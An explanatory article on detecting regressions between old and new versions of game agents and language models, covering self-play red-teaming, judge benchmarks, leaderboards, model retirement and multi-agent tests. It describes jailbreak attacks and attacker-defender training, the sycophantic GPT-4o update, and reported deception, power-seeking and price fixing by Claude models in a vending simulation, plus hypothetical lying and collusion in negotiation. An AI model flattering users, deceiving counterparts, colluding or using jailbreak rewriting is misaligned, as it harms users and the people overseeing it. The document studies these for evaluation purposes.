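In a duel, killing the opponent immediately doubles a warrior's score from 1 to 2. In a battle against ten opponents, killing one immediately raises the score only from 1 to 1.1 if everyone else survives. Kumar and colleagues point out that each new champion therefore changes the task less than the one before. If the pool keeps every champion, the newest makes up half of the opposition when there are two champions, but only a twentieth when there are twenty. Miconi objected to the hall of fame for the same reason. Limiting the history to K champions reduces the effect, because the newest champion always makes up at least 1/K of the opposition.

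A candidate can also score well in a group battle without being able to beat each past champion alone, because the champions kill one another. A developer looking for regressions would need to add one-on-one battles, which Kumar and colleagues used when analysing their results to decide whether one warrior beats another.

### Cycles fell, but strength rose either way

In the first experiment, the researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors, so each new warrior evolved against a single opponent. On average, an evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294. But 283 of the 294 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. A developer who looked only at the second figure would not notice how narrow each evolved warrior was.

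The second experiment consisted of 96 runs of many rounds each, starting from different human-written warriors. After each round, the new champion fought duels against 317 held-out human-written warriors. Its generality is the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length tested. One of the best warriors beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%.

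Increasing the history length K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-champion cycles across all runs by 77%.

A lineage can therefore cycle among its own members while improving against outsiders. With K = 1, champions cycled most but still got better against human-written programs. Similarly, Nolfi and Floreano's robots with the weaker record against their ancestors tended to beat robots from other runs. A developer can't infer from a low number of cycles that a new version is strong in general, or from rising general strength that it still beats all its ancestors.

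The runs with K = 1 still used older champions in the search, however. Each round's search began with all earlier champions among its candidates, regardless of K. A skill that the latest opponent did not test could survive in those candidates and return later. Generality might have risen less if the researchers had removed the old champions from the search as well as from the set of opponents.

The experiment suggests that a developer should choose the history for training and the history for testing separately, though it does not identify a best value of K for either. In training, a long history means that every candidate takes more battles to score, and it reduces the influence of new opponents. Testing has neither problem, because the tester can read each result separately and needs to play the games only once. A full set of duels among 20 champions, at 20 battles per pair, takes 3,800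 battles, while a search that scores 1,000 candidates in 20 battles each takes 20,000.

The champions of different runs also became more alike over the rounds in their results against the human-written programs, but not in their code. The researchers converted each program's text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and these lists stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, but it matters for anyone who picks opponents from separate runs to get independent tests, because two programs with quite different code can still win and lose against the same opponents.

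### A wider choice of old opponents in badminton

In ShuttleArena, the simulated badminton game, Ding switched to a wider range of past opponents halfway through training. Before the switch, the agent played against a pool of six checkpoints, weighted toward the newest, and against a scripted player 5% of the time. Afterwards, 15% of opponents were recent checkpoints, 5% were the very latest, 10% were scripted players, and the rest were older checkpoints.

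Ding compared this schedule with one that kept favouring recent opponents. Both continued from the same point at 3 million steps, and Ding repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Ratings levelled off at around 3 million steps under the schedule that favoured recent opponents, but kept rising until 5 or 6 million with the wider choice.

Results varied between seeds, so the difference holds only on average, and a developer with a single run could see a different result. The second schedule also doubled the share of scripted players, which may have contributed to the difference. The ratings came from matches against other self-play checkpoints, which gave an advantage to agents that had practised against a wide range of them.

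Ding's matrix of results against 30 frozen opponents, saved every 200,000 steps, comes from a single run. The cells where an agent does unexpectedly badly against an older opponent form patches away from the diagonal. Each cell covers 200 rallies, so a single odd cell may be chance, but a patch of neighbouring cells is better evidence of a weakness against one style.

Ding also tested how much a newer version's lead depends on match conditions. The agent trained for 6 million steps won 86.5% of 1,000 rallies against the agent trained for 3 million. When Ding reduced the air resistance on the shuttlecock by 20%, without retraining either agent, the newer one won only 54.0%. With 50 milliseconds added to the players' reaction time, it won 60.3%. Much of its lead was therefore specific to the settings both agents had trained in. A developer who tests old and new versions only in those settings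 could overestimate how much of an improvement will remain when the settings change.

### One language model as attacker and defender

Developers have begun to use self-play to make language models safer. In red-teaming, an attacker looks for prompts that get a model to produce harmful answers. If the attacker is also a model, the two can train against each other. The defender can then become vulnerable to old attacks again, just as a game-playing agent can start losing to opponents it used to beat.

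*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge. The defender sees only the rewritten version and answers it. A separate classifier then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Training includes harmless requests because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

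The researchers compared this with ordinary safety training, in which the defender learns from a fixed set of attacks. Both versions in the table also received some extra training to keep their conversational ability. The results are for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the models they tested:

| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
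| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Help with harmless requests that look harmful, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on three of the four sets of attacks and about equally well on the fourth, but it led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

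Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every prompt safely. If any prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it every time, and the defender could do better by refusing everything. But they do not prove that training reaches this equilibrium. Self-RedTeam uses the current model in both roles and keeps no pool of past versions. In AlphaStar's simplified experiment, self-play without past versions led to more forgetting than fictitious self-play, which includes them.

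The researchers report no test of either role against earlier checkpoints of the other. Instead, they cite the training curve, on which the defender wins more and more often, as evidence that it has learned to counter attacks that used to succeed. The curve can't establish this, because each point measures the defender against the attacker from the same stage of training. Scores of this kind also made the evolved predators and prey of the 1990s hard to interpret. The benchmark results show that the final model is safer than the original, but not whether it has lost defences it had halfway through training.

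A defender's score can also rise because the attacker gets worse. In a sample from the second half of training, the attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to write an attack 25% of the time, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. This is probably because the attacker and defender share parameters, so training the defender to be cautious makes the attacker more cautious too.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline in an attacker trained with another method, MAGIC. Against four models outside its training, its average success rate rose from 33.5% before training to 43.9% after 150 steps, then fell to 14.3% after 300. Anyone who watched only the attacker's success rate fall during training could have mistaken this regression for progress by the defender.

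### Retesting defenders against earlier attackers

Yu and colleagues propose a direct measure of what a defender has forgotten. They store the attacks that succeeded at an earlier time t₀ and replay them against the defender at a later time t:

F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀]

The average covers all the stored attacks, and a clearly positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to them.

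This definition misses an important kind of regression. Suppose a group of attacks succeeds 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 3 after training, and 60% in round 6. The defender has lost most of what it learned, yet F(1, 6) is −20 points, which looks like an improvement. Because the stored attacks are the ones that worked at the start, F shows forgetting only if the defender becomes even worse against them than it was then. A better baseline is the attacks' lowest success rate against any earlier defender, measured over enough replays to rule out luck.

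Yu and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different rounds of their own training, as in a master tournament. When a defender faced attackers from earlier rounds, at most 1.88% of attacks succeeded. Against the attacker from its own round, between 1.56% and 3.44% succeeded. Later defenders did better against every attacker, and later attackers did better against every defender. This is close to the ideal pattern and a much stronger result than a training curve, because these matches would have exposed the kind of relapse in the example above.

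However, part of each training batch came from a replay pool of past successful attacks, so the test largely measured whether practising against old attacks worked. Finding out whether the defender would have forgotten anything without replay would require running the same test on a defender trained without it. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combined replay with a single model in both roles before *DACE* did.

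The replay pool keeps a running estimate of how dangerous each attack still is:

estimated danger = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

Here s and f count the attack's successes and failures. A new attack starts with one success, which gives 2/3. By default, both counts shrink by 10% each round, so older results count for less. Unlike the quality scores in OpenAI Five's pool, the estimate can rise again if an old attack starts to work. But the system deletes an attack once the estimate falls below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2. Two failures in quick succession are enough to delete a new attack, since one success and two failures give 2/5. If the defender later forgets how to resist that attack, the pool no longer contains the attack that would reveal it. A developer can avoid this by keeping a second archive for testing and never deleting anything from it.

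In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at OpenAI, but to find out whether the attacker forgets. The attacker tried to make a defender model break higher-priority instructions. Later attacker checkpoints almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever defender checkpoint they faced. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. Comparing one attacker's results against successive defenders could also show whether the defender forgets, but the researchers discuss only the attackers.

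Held-out attacks test a model independently of its training partners. *CHASE* (2026) describes three rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training. After each round, the researchers tested the defender with five held-out attack methods and scored how harmful its answers were. The average score fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, though the defender could have become worse against one of the five methods.

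How many past attackers to keep depends partly on how much they differ. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that after 12 updates, an attacker's prompts kept only 50% of their original variety against a frozen defender, but 89% against a defender that was also learning. Each figure comes from a single run, but Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its late attacks relied on one tactic, compared with 30% for the most common tactic under self-play. Fifty late checkpoints of an attacker trained against a fixed defender would mostly repeat the same test, so a developer with limited storage would do better to keep a few attackers that use different tactics.

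## Older language models as fixed baselines

Testers can compare two language models by giving both the same prompt and having a judge, either a person or a third model, pick the better answer. Each pick counts as a win. They need a judge because a task like writing a cover letter has no clear winner, unlike a Core War battle, which can end with only one program still running. A frozen model can serve as the opponent even though the two models never interact.

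### A match without a game

AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, compares every new model with the same older model, its baseline. The software's documentation, *AlpacaEval* on PyPI, describes the procedure. The new model answers a fixed set of prompts, 805 by default according to *SP^2DPO* (2026). The software pairs each answer with the baseline's stored answer to the same prompt, puts the two in random order and has a judging model pick the better one. The new model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

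People often disagree about which answer is better, so there is no perfect standard for checking an automated judge. AlpacaEval collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, and a single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Human judgements cost $300 per thousand, compared with $13.60 for GPT-4. But a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with people 62.2% of the time, so a developer might raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer.

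AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for answer length by using a statistical model, logistic regression, to separate the effect of length from that of quality. It then calculates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. According to the documentation on PyPI, this correction raised the test's correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. The documentation still advises against using the test to decide whether to release a model.

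Arena-Hard applies the same idea to harder prompts, mostly technical problems. Arena, which runs a public site for comparing chatbots, took two prompts from each of 250 high-quality topics that users had raised there. The baseline was GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the judge graded each pair of answers on a five-step scale. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with the site's human rankings and a cost of $20 per evaluation.

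### When nearly everyone beats the baseline

AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-4 beat it on 95.3% of prompts. In September 2023, an open model called Xwin-LM took first place with 95.57%. Its lead of about 0.3 points was smaller than the standard error of GPT-4's score alone, which was 0.7. But 新智元's *首次击败GPT-4?* (2023), a Chinese news report, says that Xwin-LM beat GPT-4 on 60.61% of prompts in a direct match.

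Elo's formula explains most of the discrepancy. A model that beats GPT-4 60.61% of the time should beat text-davinci-003 96.9% of the time, which is only 1.6 points more than GPT-4 does. With 805 prompts, that is less than two standard errors, so the old baseline could no longer separate Xwin-LM from GPT-4. Against a baseline as strong as GPT-4, the same lead is 10.6 points, or more than four standard errors. The direct match doesn't prove that Xwin-LM was the better assistant, because the judge may have favored its style.

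AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline. Arena-Hard's first baseline stayed useful longer. The best of the 72 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* scored 79% against it. The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 questions and a newer baseline, o3-mini, according to bzantium (2026), a programmer who added this version to an NVIDIA testing toolkit. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* lists 16 models with an average score of 66% and a top score of 86%, so the strongest models are again moving further ahead of the baseline.

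Each time the baseline is replaced, new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones. For example, GPT-4's 95.3% win rate against text-davinci-003 doesn't directly show how it compares with a later model that scores 60% against GPT-4 Turbo. Testers who have kept the old models' answers can have the judge compare them with the new baseline's answers, without running the old models again. A developer who only wants to compare successive versions can use the previous version as the baseline, as Stockfish does, and keep an older one to detect slow declines.

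### Rankings that change with the baseline

A fixed baseline ranks models reliably only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a model that beats the baseline by more than another model does would also beat that model directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 models and AlpacaEval's prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of models, showing it the answers in both orders and asking twice for each order. They then ranked the models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time.

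Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as having moved. These swaps still matter to a developer comparing successive versions of one model, since those versions are often nearly equal.

In one example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. A developer comparing the two models would therefore report a tie if the baseline were GPT-4o, but a four-point lead for GPT-4 Turbo if it were Claude 3 Opus. With 805 prompts, chance could explain part of that lead.

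The researchers found no outright cycles in the overall win rates, but they did find them on individual prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, for four sets of three models:

| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
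| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so on this measure GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than guessing. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its preferences depended on which answer came first. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences sometimes formed cycles even when they were the same in both orders, so order did not explain every cycle. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but produced more cycles. Letting it declare ties made both problems worse.

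As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and fits a rating to all the results. When both methods corrected for length, the tournament's ranking matched a ranking from human votes slightly better than AlpacaEval's did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%. Correcting for length made a much larger difference, raising AlpacaEval's correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%, so a developer with a limited budget should do that first.

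A full tournament among 20 models takes 190 pairings, or about 610,000 calls to the judge at four calls per prompt. To add a model to an existing ranking with fewer calls, the researchers match it first against a model in the middle and then against models closer and closer to its estimated strength. For a ranking of 20 models, this takes five pairings instead of 19, with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer looking for regressions still needs to compare the new version directly with its predecessor.

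### Judges from the same family

A judging model may favour answers that resemble its own. In Kim and colleagues' grading experiment, this bias was strongest towards models from the judge's own developer. AlpacaEval's documentation warns of a related bias towards models trained on the judge's outputs, but gives no measurement of it.

The same model is often both judge and baseline. GPT-4 Turbo fills both roles in AlpacaEval 2.0, and o3-mini does by default in the NVIDIA toolkit's version of Arena-Hard. If such a judge favours its own answers, every challenger's win rate will be too low. A developer who uses a model's previous version as both judge and baseline may therefore underestimate the new version's improvement.

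When the judge comes from the same family as both versions, its bias cancels out in a direct match only if it favours both equally. It may favour one more, for example because the developer trained the newer version on the judge's preferences. A second judge from another developer can help detect this. Suppose the family's own judge picks the new version on 58% of 805 prompts, and the outside judge picks it on 51%. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. To find out which judge is right, the developer would need people to read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree.

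### Old and new models in one public rating

On Arena's site, formerly known as Chatbot Arena, people act as the judges. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each model i a strength π_i:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

This is equivalent to Elo's formula, with the rating equal to 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. Two models that were never on the site at the same time can still get comparable ratings if a chain of common opponents connects them.

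Such a chain works only if conditions stay the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 243 public models using data on about two million votes and found that 205 had practically stopped appearing in matches, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of visitors' prompts in languages other than English also rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A withdrawn model's rating therefore reflects the prompts of its own time, and a newer model can look better or worse than it because the prompts have changed.

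The researchers simulated this with four models and 2,000 votes, in which the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When they withdrew D halfway through, the final ranking put A and D too low and B and C too high. In another simulation, seven models had too few opponents in common, and four of them ended up in the wrong order. The simulations show that withdrawals can distort a ranking, but the researchers did not measure how much withdrawals had distorted the real one.

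They also found that the site showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this imbalance would only make the ratings of rarely shown models less precise. But when results depend on the particular pairing, a model's rating also depends on which opponents it meets.

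Developers could also test unreleased variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, just as some patches pass Stockfish's tests by luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The 17-point difference is well within chance, but a developer could benefit from it by publishing only the higher score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

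Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena disputed several of their claims. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing but gave conflicting figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. With that many votes, luck alone would produce a gain of roughly 11 points. Larger gains would require some variants to be truly better, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of the site.

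Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of withdrawn models. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once.

A model tested repeatedly on the site can also overfit to the site's prompts. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received from it in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. In one experiment, the researchers trained three copies of a model with different shares of data from the site. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard's prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the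 result doesn't show a gain of that size on the site itself. The experiment is still a warning for developers who test successive versions on the same prompts and also train on similar ones.

### Losing access to old opponents

Testers can rely on an old version's stored answers only while the prompts stay the same. For new prompts, they have to be able to run the old version. OpenAI withdrew both GPT-4-0314 and the GPT-4 Turbo version used in AlpacaEval 2.0 on 26 March 2026, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* and a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Their answers to the benchmark prompts still exist, but AlpacaEval also needs GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, which has to be run to evaluate new answers.

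A retired model can also seem to be still available. Make, a service for automating office work, sent requests for some retired models to GPT-4.1 instead, although its menus might still display the old names. A regression test run through Make would have used a different opponent without warning. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). If the replacement is stronger, the new version under test will win less often and appear to have regressed.

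Even before a model is retired, its name may not identify a frozen version. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's model names, which refer to fixed snapshots, with OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna tiers, where the underlying checkpoint can change. Testers can check for an unannounced change by regularly giving the supposed old version the same prompts and comparing its answers with saved ones. This serves the same purpose as the signatures Stockfish's developers use to identify a version, but it needs many prompts because the answers vary from run to run.

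Companies now withdraw commercial models quickly. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, after 14 months. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI will sometimes sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, according to its *Deprecations*.

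Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the parameters of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for as long as the company exists. It made this commitment partly because researchers can still learn from comparing past models with current ones. Keeping a model publicly available costs much more than storing it, because the expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

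Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the Claude app, and developers can request access to it. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models. In December 2026, its page on retirements still referred to the 2025 commitment and to the company's hope of making past models public again.

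Preserving old models helps Anthropic more than it helps outsiders. The company can test a new version against any earlier one it has kept, but an independent tester who suspects a regression may have no way to run the old version. Openly released models don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

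The new version had done well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. OpenAI published no figures from the standard tests or the A/B test.

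Some expert testers had reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will win more comparisons, and collecting more votes will only make the wrong result look more certain. The same preference had probably affected training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. When training and testing both rely on what users like, the test can't detect the harm of pleasing them too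 much.

OpenAI had tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought that they may have caused the problem in combination. It did test the combined version of GPT-4o before release, but not for the behaviour that went wrong. Stockfish's retests of January 2020 had shown no sign of such an interaction between changes.

The previous version was most useful as a fallback. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, then took about 24 hours to return all users to the older model. A developer who deletes old versions to save money also loses the ability to roll back.

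Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions of such problems could be enough to block one, even when the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates with a list of known limitations.

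OpenAI also had trouble replacing GPT-4o altogether. According to AI Central, it reversed its first attempt to retire the model after users complained, and removed it from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026. Many of those users presumably valued something in the old model that its successors' better scores didn't measure.

### Losses hidden by an average gain

A test of sycophancy could use prompts on which the old version had reliably disagreed with a mistaken user, and count how often the new one gives in. Each such case is a negative flip, the kind of loss that Sheng and Lu counted. A positive flip is a gain, an item that only the new version gets right. The change in the total score is the difference between the two:

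new score − old score = positive flips − negative flips

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850. This gain of 5 percentage points is compatible with very different numbers of flips:

| | Negative flips | Positive flips | Share of the old version's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| An intermediate case | 60 | 110 | 7.5% |
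| Most possible | 150 | 200 | 19% |

In the last case, a user who relied on the old version's correct answers would find that the new version gets almost one in five of them wrong, despite its better average. The gain is also less certain when many answers flip. By the formula for paired comparisons, 50 extra correct answers is about seven standard errors in the first case but only 2.7 in the last.

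Some negative flips are noise. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs of that same model will produce about 25 negative flips. The tester should therefore first compare the old version with itself to see how many flips to expect without any change. Repeating the questions then separates real losses from noise. If the old version answers a question correctly in all ten attempts and the new one in only two, the drop is almost certainly a regression.

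Prompts without a correct answer need a different measure, because an overall win rate can hide regressions. A new version that wins 60% of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons against an older one still loses about 320. Many of these losses will be near ties. A loss is worth reading when the judge strongly prefers the old answer regardless of which answer it sees first, especially if such losses cluster in one subject.

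A cluster of losses can be serious and still barely affect the average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts come from users who describe a delusion and ask for agreement. If the new version wins 56% of the other 980 comparisons and loses all 20 of these, its overall win rate is still about 55%. The developer will notice the problem only if they report those 20 separately and the judge prefers the answer that disagrees with the user.

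## Bargaining, deception and collusion between model versions

When a judge compares stored answers, the old and new versions of a model never interact. But language models also work as agents that bargain, trade and set prices, sometimes with other models. A win rate sums up a chess match, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not a negotiation, where both sides can gain from a deal and both lose if the talks fail. A new version can also raise its negotiation score in ways its developers would not want.

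Suppose a seller would accept any price above $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, so a deal gives them $40 to share. When the old version is the seller, it always agrees on $80 and gains $20. A new version that holds out for $90 gains $30 per deal, but if a third of its negotiations fail, it averages $20, the same as before, while its buyers' average gain falls from $20 to less than $7. If the new version instead gets $90 every time by inventing a rival offer, its average score rises to $30, and an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether it lied or bargained better.

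Collusion may not affect a win rate. Two model versions that run competing vending machines and buy soda for $1 a can might compete down to a price of $1.50 and sell 100 cans each, for a profit of $50 each. If they agree to charge $2.50 and sell 60 cans each, they make $90 each. They tie in both cases, but customers pay $1 more per can when the two collude.

### Changing one seat at a time

To measure how a new version's conduct has changed, a tester can use a frozen older model as the counterpart and change only the model in the other seat:

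| Round | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | predecessor | frozen counterpart |
| 2 | new version | frozen counterpart |
| 3 | frozen counterpart | predecessor |
| 4 | frozen counterpart | new version |

The instructions, starting money and private price limits stay the same throughout. Comparing rounds 1 and 2 shows how the new version has changed as a seller, and comparing rounds 3 and 4 shows how it has changed as a buyer. Swapping roles matters because one role may have an advantage, as White does in chess, and because a version may have become more honest in one role and less honest in the other.

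In every round, the tester records both sides' scores, how often talks end in a deal, and conduct such as false statements, broken promises and agreements at a third party's expense. If the new version's score rises while the counterpart's falls by the same amount, the new version has taken a larger share without increasing the total.

The predecessor can serve as the frozen counterpart. It then plays a copy of itself in both rounds 1 and 3, so the tester needs to run only one of those rounds. But related models may behave differently with each other than with unrelated models, as the Hanabi agents did in cross-play, so an older model from another developer is a useful second counterpart.

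### Frozen co-players in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer tests from DeepMind, keeps the counterparts fixed in this way. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes about 85 tests built on 21 small video games for two to sixteen players. Agents can train in each game without limit, but never with the test's bots, which are frozen agents that the researchers trained separately. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots, and the test checks whether their habits hold up with a few unfamiliar agents present. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which have to fit in with them.

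*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor test in which 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster the more there are of their colour. Four tested agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones, so the visitors do best by planting green too.

The main score counts only the tested agents' average reward, rescaled so that tests are comparable:

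score = (agents' reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest reward, and an exploiter trained directly against that test's bots usually gets the highest. AlphaStar's exploiters similarly trained against its main agents.

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents to maximize their own reward and prosocial agents to maximize the average reward of all players. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two coordination games, two of the prosocial methods did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their agents scored closer to random with the bots. These agents had learned only to cooperate because everyone they met in training cooperated too, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them.

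By the main score, prosocial training looks like a regression in these games, but the bots generally earned more when they played with prosocial agents. In Chicken, where players do worst if both refuse to yield, the bots' earnings rose greatly but became slightly less equal. In Clean Up, where players harvest berries that stop growing unless someone cleans the river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Whether the prosocial agents are better depends on the game and on whose reward the tester counts.

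In another mode, every player is a copy of the same agent. In a game about keeping two chemical reactions going, agents trained with a method called OPRE did well with each other and with the bots but badly with copies of themselves. Some had specialized in part of the work and relied on other players to do the rest.

The second version of Melting Pot has over 50 games and 250 tests. Agapiou and colleagues trained each method three times per game instead of once, and also tested checkpoints saved throughout training. Successive checkpoints played with the same frozen bots, so the results can show a model getting worse with one group of bots while its training score keeps rising.

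Agapiou and colleagues chose some training settings partly by how well agents learned when they trained directly against the test bots, though not by the test scores. The ranking of the methods also changed between the two versions of Melting Pot, and the simplest method moved from last place to first. The researchers mainly credit a new component that rescales rewards, but they had also added tests and changed the computing setup. When agents and their opponents change together, we can't tell from a new ranking which change was responsible.

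Melting Pot scores can mislead unless researchers also watch how the agents play. In one cooking test, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the competent bots' way. In a coin-collecting game, all the trained agents scored well only because the random agent did so poorly. When the researchers watched the trained agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

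### Bargaining with simulated suppliers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, measures how much language models earn and how they behave. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts, so the results show how it behaves under strong pressure to make money.

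The solo runs come close to changing only one participant, since successive versions bargain in the same simulated market. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". According to a post by Andon Labs' founder, reproduced on Backlist, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 had a weakness against adversarial agents.

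Opus 4.8 behaved better, however. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, except for price fixing, which was less frequent. A developer who looked only at the bank balance would have seen a regression and missed this improvement.

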